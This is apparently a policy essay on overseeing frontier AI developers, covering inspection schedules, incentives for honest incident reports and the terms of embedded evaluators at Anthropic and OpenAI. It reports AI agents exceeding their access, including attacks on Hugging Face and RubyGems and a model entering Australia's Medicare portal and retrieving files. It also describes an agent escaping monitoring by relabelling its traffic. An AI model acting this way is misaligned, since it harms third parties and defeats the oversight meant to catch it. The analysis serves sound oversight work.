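When both aims matter, the best schedule may combine announced and surprise inspections. After each inspection, the firm has a period without inspections, which Varas and colleagues call a "holiday". When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and the rest at random times. With the numbers above and a four-month holiday, it would inspect about 40 per cent of firms when the holiday ended and the others on average a year after that. The length of the holiday can depend on the last result. British school inspectors have similarly returned to inadequate schools after two years and to outstanding ones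 after five.

Fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap, because a regulator that inspects often to gather information also gives firms enough reason to put in effort. Random timing is better when they are expensive. An AI regulator could therefore run cheap automated tests on a schedule and keep the dates of in-depth reviews secret.

The firm in the model is motivated only by its reputation. Illinois will require developers to publish their audit findings, so they will have some reputation to protect, though many customers may care more about price and performance. Varas and colleagues expect direct penalties to favour fixed dates, since penalties give a firm another reason to maintain quality. But quality in their example lasts for about a year, while a developer can switch monitoring on or off in an afternoon. Varas and colleagues find that purely random inspections are best in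 the extreme case where quality changes very quickly and inspections are correspondingly cheap.

The regulator must also keep its promise to inspect at random. If developers behave well because they expect visits, the regulator can save money by skipping them. Varas and colleagues suggest that a regulator overseeing many firms could commit to inspecting a certain fraction of them in each period. This is harder with a handful of frontier developers, because nobody could tell whether a year without visits was due to chance or neglect. To address this, an outside body could draw the dates, keep them sealed and publish them afterwards.

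### Producing breakthroughs and preventing breakdowns

*Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model by Ball and Knoepfle in which the choice depends on a different factor, the main effect of effort. Inspections should come at regular intervals if effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and at random if it mainly prevents breakdowns.

In this model, either event ends the project, and so does an inspection that finds past neglect. Neglecting the work delays the breakthrough, so a neglectful entrepreneur will probably still be running the project when a fixed inspection date arrives. A diligent entrepreneur will often have finished by then, so the inspector doesn't need to visit.

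A bank that neglects its risks, however, may fail long before a distant inspection, so the threat of that inspection deters it less. Suppose neglect gives the bank a 50 per cent chance of failing within a year. The threat of an inspection twelve months away is then only half as strong as it would be if the bank were certain to survive until then, whereas the threat of one a month away is 94 per cent as strong. If inspections are random, there is always a chance that the next one will come soon.

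This seems to favour random reviews for frontier AI, where a regulator mostly wants developers to prevent breakdowns, but the argument is strong only if neglect is likely to end the project soon. If neglect adds a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year, the developer will almost certainly still be operating on any fixed review date, so fixed and random schedules deter neglect almost equally well. Many failures also leave the developer in business, as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did. For rare disasters, the better case for surprise reviews rests on how easily the developer can hide or undo a violation before an announced one.

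The same framework can include evidence that fades. Random inspections are better if a burst of good work just before an inspection can cover up earlier neglect. If inspections sometimes miss neglect, a second one straight after the first is unlikely to find anything new, so the best schedule may have a period without inspections after each one, followed by random inspections. This is similar to the holiday in the model by Varas and colleagues.

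### One review in the middle of a project

A regulator that can conduct only one serious review during a project must decide when to hold it. Cetemen and colleagues study this choice for an employer who can pay a worker only up to a cap. A review partway through lets the employer use the rest of the job as an additional reward. A worker who has done well can continue on easier terms, while one who has done badly faces a harder standard or loses the job. An exceptional performer may receive the full payment at once and stop work.

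A very early review does harm because results still depend too much on luck to show effort clearly. In this model, the clarity of the evidence grows with the square root of time. In a one-year project, a review after one week would distinguish hard work from idleness only 14 per cent as clearly as one at the end, compared with 50 per cent after three months and 71 per cent after six.

Waiting improves the evidence but leaves less future work to offer as a reward. If the cap on payments is tight, the best review date is therefore some way from both the beginning and the end. An employer that can pay large rewards does better with no interim review. Cetemen and colleagues also find that choosing the date at random can help by easing the trade-off between better evidence and more time left to motivate the worker.

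Like this employer, a regulator pays no bonuses and may be able to impose only small fines, so continued permission is the main reward it can offer. If it plans to decide during a twelve-month permission whether a developer has earned a longer one, the model suggests waiting for several months of evidence but deciding before the permission is about to expire.

This advice does not apply to reviews meant to detect danger. The employer wants to know only how hard the worker tried, whereas a regulator may need to stop a harmful AI model in the first week after release. The employer-worker model also assumes that neither side can see how the work is going except at the review and at the end. A developer can monitor its own AI models all the time, so it could adjust its effort if it was heading for a bad result.

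### Evidence from hospitals and workplaces

American hospitals earn accreditation through unannounced, week-long inspections every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, using data from 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03 per cent of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the other weeks.

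The effect was largest at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. After adjusting for other differences, Barnett and colleagues put the fall at 0.38 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be very small. They found no significant change in admissions or length of stay, which suggests that hospitals did not lower mortality simply by admitting fewer people. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the researchers could not say which changes in behaviour were responsible. Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer.

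The study is better evidence for the effect of being watched than for the effect of surprise. Care seems to have improved when the inspectors arrived and slipped back after they left, so the threat of an unannounced visit apparently did not keep staff at their best all year. Even inspectors who gave no warning saw better care than patients usually received. Reviewers of an AI developer should therefore examine records from before their arrival as well as what staff do during the visit.

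Varas and colleagues cite an experiment by Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) on random inspections by California's workplace safety regulator. Injury rates at the inspected companies fell by 9.4 per cent compared with companies that had no inspection. Because the selection was random, the inspections probably caused the fall. However, the experiment compared inspection with no inspection, so it cannot show whether announced inspections would have reduced injuries less.

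Random selection can waste visits on firms that are already behaving well, as it did with the factories in Gujarat. A regulator can avoid this by choosing the developer that worries it most, and can still make the visit a surprise by keeping the date secret.

### Whether surprise visits to AI developers are practical

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that spot checks, in which a developer knows that a review will fall within an agreed period but not exactly when, may be difficult and expensive. The developer may need time to vet the reviewers, prepare secure devices for them, set up access to its systems, and find staff to supervise them and answer questions. It might also have to pause or change a large training run. Developers may well refuse such reviews if they can.

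Inspectors in other industries make unannounced visits. Charnock and colleagues mention international nuclear safeguards, American food and drug factories, and British food hygiene. Reviewers at an AI developer may see training methods that rivals would want, so nuclear safeguards, which also involve sites with strict security, are a closer comparison than inspections of restaurant kitchens, where there are few secrets to protect.

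Much of the preparation for a visit does not depend on its date. At the start of the access term, a developer and an auditor could agree on who may come, what they may see and how they must protect it, and complete the vetting. Only the date and subject of each visit would remain secret. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on the terms of access in advance for all kinds of embedded assessment.

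A day's notice would often be a reasonable compromise. It would give the developer time to arrange a room, devices and supervisors, but not to hire a safety team or retrain a model. The developer could still switch monitoring back on in that time, so reviewers would need logs from before the notice to detect that it had been off.

Reviewers can also announce the date of a visit but not what they will examine. The body that oversees auditors of American public companies similarly inspects audit firms every year or every three years, depending on their size, and examines a random sample of their past audits. If an AI developer switched off its monitoring on 20 days in the past year, and reviewers check the logs for 30 randomly chosen days, they have about an 83 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20, however well the developer behaves during the visit. This works only if the logs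 are complete and the developer cannot alter them.

Reviewers can read logs without stopping a training run, and Charnock and colleagues point out that they can also test intermediate versions of a model while training continues. Live tests of safeguards are more disruptive, because a mock attack on a monitoring system may set off false alarms. A developer could label the reviewers' traffic so that staff can filter those alarms out. But if the reviewers wanted to measure how staff respond, the developer would have to restrict the label to a few people, because anyone who saw it would know which alerts were tests.

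Surprise adds little when the developer doesn't know what the reviewers will find, because a company can't hide a weakness it hasn't noticed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, in the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The tester could relabel an agent's traffic by changing a single setting, which removed it from the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered some of the weaknesses it found very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A one-day surprise visit could easily have missed them.

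Anthropic agreed to that review in advance, and OpenAI likewise agreed to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research after the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers that choose when to invite reviewers may do so when they expect good results. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would weaken that control by letting the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time.

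Evaluators who work inside a developer don't need to arrange a surprise visit. The United States keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and its national bank supervisor has a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of this kind, with periodic and triggered reviews as a stopgap where it is not yet possible. Continuous assessment would require more staff from both the evaluator and the developer.

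A permanent team can still become predictable. If it reads the monitoring logs on the first Monday of every month, the developer's staff will know when to have them in order. They may also move awkward conversations to channels the team cannot see. The team therefore needs to choose for itself what to look at each day and open the records without asking, because each request for the developer's approval also gives the developer notice.

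## Getting truthful reports when bad news can shorten a permission

A regulator that learns of a dangerous flaw in a model will often want to shorten the developer's permission. But much of the bad news about a frontier model comes from its developer, which has less reason to share it if each report costs it months of revenue. The developer may instead leave out the worst findings, send them late or deny having any.

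### When reporting pays

Suppose a model earns $10 million a month and its developer discovers a serious flaw. If the developer reports the flaw, the regulator takes three months off the permission, which costs the developer $D$, or $30 million. If the developer conceals it, the regulator finds out with probability $q$, takes off the same three months and adds a penalty, $F$. Concealment therefore costs $q(D+F)$ on average, and reporting pays when this is at least $D$:

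$$q(D+F) \ge D, \quad\text{or}\quad F \ge \frac{D(1-q)}{q}.$$

If the regulator has a 25 per cent chance of discovering concealment, the penalty must be at least $90 million to make reporting worthwhile. With a $3 million penalty, the highest fine in the state laws, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 91 per cent.

The deterrence condition for surprise reviews applied to a developer deciding whether to cut corners. In this section, the flaw already exists, and the developer may have done nothing wrong before it decides what to tell the regulator.

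More frequent reviews raise $q$. Suppose that evidence of the flaw survives for a year and each review has an independent 25 per cent chance of finding it. With annual reviews, the necessary penalty is $90 million. Half-yearly reviews raise the chance of discovery to 44 per cent and reduce the penalty to $39 million, while quarterly reviews raise the chance to 68 per cent and reduce the penalty to $14 million. The gain is smaller if successive reviews tend to miss the same things.

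A harsher response to reports raises $D$. If the regulator shortens the permission by six months instead of three, the necessary penalty doubles to $180 million. A regulator that tries to look tough this way may receive fewer reports.

Short permission periods can also raise $D$. A developer with two years left on its permission might lose three months by reporting a flaw. If renewal is due next week, however, the regulator can refuse a whole new term without proving a breach. If refusal would cost the developer twelve months' revenue, or $120 million, the necessary penalty is $360 million. A developer that must renew every month always faces such a decision within weeks. A regulator that wants honest reports is therefore better off shortening the time between reviews than shortening the permission period.

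### A model with a penalty phase

Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational Enforcement*, worked out how a regulator could get honest reports from a firm it can check only through costly inspections. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in the published version, cite Boeing as a warning. By 2018 the company was certifying nearly all its own work, and two crashes of its 737 MAX then killed 346 people.

In the model, a firm is either compliant or not, and only the firm knows which. Its compliance can change at random times. Effort makes compliance more likely but can't guarantee it, so even a hard-working firm sometimes has a breach to report.

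As long as the firm reports that it is compliant, it pays no fines and the regulator inspects it at fixed intervals. If an inspection shows that the firm lied, the regulator imposes the largest penalty it can. When the firm reports a breach, it pays a lump sum and then a steady fine until it is compliant again. The regulator suspends inspections during this period because the firm would not gain by falsely admitting a breach.

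The lump sum depends on when the firm reports a breach. A firm that has recently passed an inspection might keep quiet about a breach and hope to fix it before the next inspection. So that the firm never gains by waiting, the lump sum starts at zero just after an inspection and rises until, just before the next one, admitting a breach is as bad for the firm as being caught lying.

Suppose a hypothetical firm spends $5 million a year on full effort and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. A shock occurs once a year on average, and full effort gives the firm an 80 per cent chance of being compliant afterwards. The regulator's harshest sanction is equivalent to a $100 million loss. With these figures, the model's equations give an inspection every 14.7 months for as long as the firm reports compliance. The lump sum for reporting a breach rises to $6.5 million halfway between inspections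 and $17.7 million just before the next one, and the steady fine is $8.2 million a year.

If the regulator could commit to random inspections, it would need only one every four and a half years on average, and no lump sum. Without that commitment, random dates save nothing. Fixed dates give the regulator a reason to turn up, because the firm would notice a missed inspection and stop making an effort. Achim and Knoepfle point to German banking supervision as a way to make random inspections credible. One body schedules the audits and the central bank carries them out, so the body that decides on an audit doesn't bear its cost.

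The US Environmental Protection Agency already uses something similar to the penalty phase. It reduces penalties for firms that find and promptly disclose their own violations, and Achim and Knoepfle report that it also suspends inspections until those firms comply again.

A regulator of AI developers could copy only part of this. In the model, the regulator learns everything it needs to know from an admission. But when a developer reports that an agent has escaped its test environment, the regulator still doesn't know how far the agent got or whether others did the same. It could cancel the next routine review but would still have to investigate the incident. It might also have to restrict the AI model, since a fine does not protect anyone while the breach lasts. Wagner and Knoepfle allow for penalties other than money, such as restricted access to resources, so the penalty phase for an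 AI model could be a limited release that ends when the developer has fixed the flaw.

### Why a developer might hide good results

Developers can have reason to hide good news too. Under central planning, a factory that beat its production target could expect a higher target the next year, so its manager had a reason to limit output. Economists call this the ratchet effect, which Martin Weitzman analysed in 1980. In 1985, Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole showed why an efficient firm might imitate an inefficient one if the planner cannot promise to ignore what it learns.

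Suppose a developer gains $1 for every point by which it beats a safety standard, perhaps because customers trust it more. At each renewal, the regulator moves the standard by a share $a$ of the gap between the standard and the developer's latest result. One extra point now raises the next standard by $a$, the one after by $a(1-a)$, and so on. If the developer discounts the future at a rate $r$ per permission period, it keeps only

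$$\frac{r}{r+a}$$

of each dollar. With a 10 per cent yearly discount rate and $a$ at one half, the developer keeps about 17 cents if renewals are yearly and 55 cents if they come every five years.

For example, a developer required to block 95 per cent of attempts to misuse its model may find a cheap filter that blocks 99 per cent. If it reports this, the regulator may require 99 per cent in the next permission, even though the filter may not work as well on the next model. The developer might therefore report 96 per cent, and the regulator would not learn how much protection was available.

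The public still wants standards to rise when safety becomes cheaper. As a compromise, the regulator could leave the standard unchanged for the current model and raise it for every developer's next model after a fixed delay. The developer that found the better method would get some benefit first, and its rivals would also have to improve. But with so few frontier developers, one company's results will still affect the standard it has to meet.

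### Triggers that only the developer can see

A trigger works badly if the only party that can report the event loses by reporting it. Some events are public, but others leave traces only in the developer's own records. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and each report is again assumed to cost the developer $30 million.

| Event that triggers a review | Who else might notice | Chance of discovery if the developer says nothing | Penalty needed |
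|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of a new model | Everyone | Close to 100% | Almost none |
| Agent breaks into an outside system | The system's owner | 50% | $30 million |
| Internal monitoring fails | Staff and embedded evaluators | 25% | $90 million |
| Large capability gain in an internal test | The team that ran the test | 5% | $570 million |

A developer may also decide that an event does not need to be reported. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in spring 2026. OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. The company later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders made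 them public.

If the trigger is a test result, a developer can avoid setting it off by testing less often. The regulator can reduce this problem by also using triggers that are hard to miss, such as the start of a large training run, and by specifying in advance which tests the developer must run and when.

### The Medicare disclosure

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, using published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached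 anyone's medical records.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
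| 11 September | Services Australia reads the e-mail, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability, informs the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |

The delay comprised 54 days up to 12 August and 29 days after. OpenAI apparently did not know until August what its model had done, and found out only by reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. A penalty for concealment could not have made it report something it had not noticed. By 12 August it knew, and a 72-hour deadline starting then would have expired 26 days before the e-mail. Meanwhile, the portal stayed online with a flaw that someone else could have found.

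OpenAI also had a better opportunity to raise the incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and neither man mentioned it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites the Guardian.

The case is weak evidence that developers conceal incidents to protect a permission, because the dates don't show why OpenAI waited and it had no Australian permission to lose. It is better evidence that $q$ can be low even when there is a victim, since Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI almost three months later. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

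On 16 September, six days after the e-mail, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports that did not include the Medicare case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports no fixed timetable for complex ones. Cases that affect a third party fall into this last group, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. A company may have good reason to delay publication until the victim has fixed the flaw, but that does not justify a delay in telling the victim. A reporting rule therefore needs separate deadlines for private notice and for publication.

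### Leniency for prompt reports

The regulator can reduce what a developer loses by reporting bad news promptly. If the developer loses half as much as it would if caught concealing the news, its loss in the example is $15 million, and the extra penalty needed to deter concealment falls from $90 million to $30 million. If it loses a quarter as much, no extra penalty is needed.

But leniency also lowers the cost of having a flaw, so developers have less reason to prevent one. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of a flaw from 50 to 10 per cent. If a flaw costs the developer $30 million, the safeguard saves it $12 million on average and is worth buying. If leniency reduces that cost to $15 million, the safeguard saves only $6 million, less than its price. Leniency has a similar limit in Achim and Knoepfle's model. A firm that reports a breach must still end up sufficiently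 worse off than a compliant one, or firms will stop making an effort to comply.

The regulator should reduce punishment for developers that report problems but remain free to stop a dangerous model, even though a suspension, like a penalty, costs the developer revenue. It can limit that loss by leaving the developer's other permissions in place and ending the suspension as soon as a fix passes its tests. It should also avoid treating a long list of reports as proof of poor safety, because a developer with no reports may have looked less carefully or disclosed less.

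A prompt report will often be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia mentioned no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement later that month, according to IT-Online, listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. If the regulator punished honest mistakes like this, company lawyers would hold every report until they were sure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, telling an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". A regulator could accept partial reports without penalty as long as the developer completes and corrects them by a set date.

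### Penalties for concealment

A single large penalty for any late report can prolong concealment, because a developer that has missed the deadline may decide it has nothing to gain by coming forward. Suppose reporting costs the developer $30 million in lost permission, and being caught concealing the problem costs it that plus a $150 million penalty. If the chance of discovery is still 25 per cent, staying silent costs $45 million on average, so the developer would still come forward late if the extra penalty for lateness were below $15 million. The lateness penalty could start small and rise with each week of delay, but it should stay below that level.

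The regulator also has to prove that the developer knew, which it can do with internal records such as OpenAI's entry of 12 August. But a penalty that depends on knowledge gives developers a reason not to look for problems, so the rules must also require them to search their records.

Even a heavy penalty may not make a company's reports completely honest. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) considers a company that tells an auditor what mix of tasks its AI system handles. The company can make the system look more reliable by overstating the share of easy tasks. The regulator later compares the declared mix with logs of real use and charges a penalty that grows with the square of the error. For a very small exaggeration, the gain is larger than the penalty, so the company will always exaggerate slightly. Quadrupling the penalty halves the upper limit on the error. The numerical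 tests use only synthetic data, but the result suggests setting the penalty according to how much exaggeration the regulator can tolerate.

### Whistleblowers and independent logs

Employees can report problems that their employer conceals from the regulator. Suppose a review has a 25 per cent chance of finding a concealed flaw, and five employees who know about it each have an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. Their possible reports raise $q$ from 25 to about 56 per cent and cut the necessary penalty from $90 million to $24 million. In practice, the five may all keep quiet for the same reason, such as loyalty or owning company shares that would lose value in a scandal.

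OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag an incident, but senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express. Letting employees flag incidents may help the company learn about problems sooner, but it does little to help a regulator learn about problems those leaders prefer to keep quiet. For that, employees need a way to report to the regulator without the company's approval, and legal protection when they use it.

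A cloud provider or an embedded evaluator could hold tamper-proof records of what a developer's agents did, so that evidence of a problem would not depend on someone having the courage to report it. The Medicare case shows that someone also has to search the records. OpenAI had enough evidence to reconstruct the intrusion in August, but it had to review billions of runs to find it. A regulator could require automatic searches for signs of access to outside systems, with the results sent to the evaluator and the developer at the same time. The logs would contain trade secrets and perhaps personal data, so whoever held them would need strong security.

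Logs would miss activity that the developer never recorded, and they are less useful for finding a dangerous capability that shows up only in a test nobody has run. For incidents that leave a trace, logs would let the regulator rely less on fines it may never be able to collect. If logs and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 56 per cent, and a prompt report cost the developer $15 million, half as much as being caught, concealment would cost almost $17 million on average. Reporting would then be cheaper even without an extra penalty for concealment.

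## Securing the auditor's access against the developer

An embedded evaluator can search a developer's records only while the developer lets it in, which exposes the evaluator to hold-up.

### What an auditor stands to lose

Outside evaluators spend their first weeks at a developer learning how its systems fit together, which logs they can rely on and whom to ask. Much of that knowledge is useless anywhere else. Suppose a team of six needs two months to learn one developer's systems and has a four-month access term. If the developer renews, the team can do four more months of useful work. If it has to start again at another developer, it can do only two. Renewal therefore gains the team 12 person-months of useful work, and the auditor might accept a demand, such as a vaguer sentence in its report, if it would lose less than that by agreeing. If no other developer will give the team access,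 renewal gains it all 24 person-months.

Before the end of a two-year period, four-month terms give the developer five chances to threaten not to renew the auditor's access, while a single two-year term gives it none. If the auditor writes one report per four-month term, it publishes every report shortly before a renewal decision. With a two-year term and quarterly reports, it publishes the first report 21 months before the decision, and the developer will have seven more reports to judge the auditor by.

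Short terms also give the auditor less reason to learn about the developer. If a test tool built for one developer takes three person-months to write and saves one person-month on each report, the auditor recovers the time after three reports. An auditor with one report to write won't build the tool unless it is fairly confident of two renewals. Otherwise it will use general tests, which could easily miss something like the relabelled traffic that METR found at Anthropic.

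A long access term protects the auditor from pressure only if the developer cannot end or narrow the access early. A two-year contract that the developer can end on 30 days' notice puts about as much pressure on the auditor as a series of one-month terms. The developer can also deprive the auditor of evidence without ending the contract, by taking a month to answer each request or reassigning the only engineer who understands the monitoring system.

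A developer can have leverage over an auditor it does not pay. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A developer that wanted to put pressure on METR would therefore have to restrict its access or threaten to.

A developer that sends evaluators away also loses the time it spent vetting and equipping them. If it has told customers that outsiders are checking its safety, sending the evaluators away will also be awkward, but that restrains the developer only if the customers find out.

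### The first visits, March to August 2026

METR (2026) tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in March, then gave the company a 26-page report and shared a redacted version with only some METR staff. METR had no right to return. Charnock and colleagues describe the visit as a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned.

METR published more detailed findings in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed information important to METR's conclusions, so readers can tell whether a removal matters even though they can't see what was removed.

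OpenAI's terms that summer were tighter. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol remotely in June under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for what it published, as its summary disclosed (METR, 2026).

OpenAI then hosted one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, from 21 July to 11 August, to test the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, and the researchers had agreed not to disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they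 had not verified this. A longer access term would have let them check.

The second visit was the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Three researchers, two of them from METR, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, so that they could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier drafts of their report. That still gave them at most 18 person-days to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 and often did unreliable work (figures from Charnock and colleagues).

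The terms limited the investigators as much as the time did. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any information not already public. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived.

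The investigators were asking OpenAI for more time while the company was reading their drafts, which is when an auditor is most vulnerable to pressure. Nothing suggests that OpenAI granted the extra days in exchange for a gentler report.

### Two pledges and what Anthropic did next

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei also thought evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

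In private negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two Reuters sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over the full text of reports. Both companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

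That restriction would protect secrets, but an evaluator that accepted it would have no second placement to fall back on. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so any such rule presumably applies to individuals. An evaluation organisation could comply by keeping a separate team for each developer, though each team would need its own two months to learn.

By 15 October, Anthropic had given access to six METR employees. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions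 without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

This is the broadest access any of these evaluators has had, and it meets much of Amodei's pledge. The published terms cover what METR may see and publish, but they include no minimum duration and no list of grounds on which Anthropic could end the arrangement, so it is less clear how secure the access is.

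Anthropic gives its other evaluators weaker rights than METR. It is setting up three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

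Starting with a trial is reasonable, since a developer should not have to open its systems to an organisation it has never worked with. But SecureBio is now writing a review of a company that will later decide whether to move it up a tier. Anthropic could remove that pressure by publishing the requirements for moving up and having someone outside the company decide whether an evaluator has met them.

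### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in his newsletter, thezvi, and quotes from the announcements.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who run them, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and the two plan about eight more weeks in early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It will also assess monitoring if it and OpenAI can agree on the scope. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings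 of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, but Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

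Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or the logs to publish this. OpenAI could refuse to confirm it and might have grounds to withhold the logs. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how this limited its conclusions.

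| Assessment | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 person, 3 weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Private report; more detail published in May |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August (monitoring) | 2 people, 3 weeks | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | Broad summary; redactions not disclosed |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August (Hugging Face) | 3 people, 6 days | Transcripts and messages; main model unavailable | Public report; OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
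| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 people, ongoing | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed; METR can dispute redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | 6 people, 4 months | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff selected by OpenAI | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed in November | 6 weeks, perhaps 8 more in 2027 | Selected models and alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |

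### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Many safety researchers think these agreements fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). This rule may well discourage employees from raising safety concerns with Apollo.

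Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, recalled that he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they had to, given Altman's promise. He has a grievance against the company, but his account fits the published terms. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

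OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive research tools. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the announcement also promises more embedded work after this first phase.

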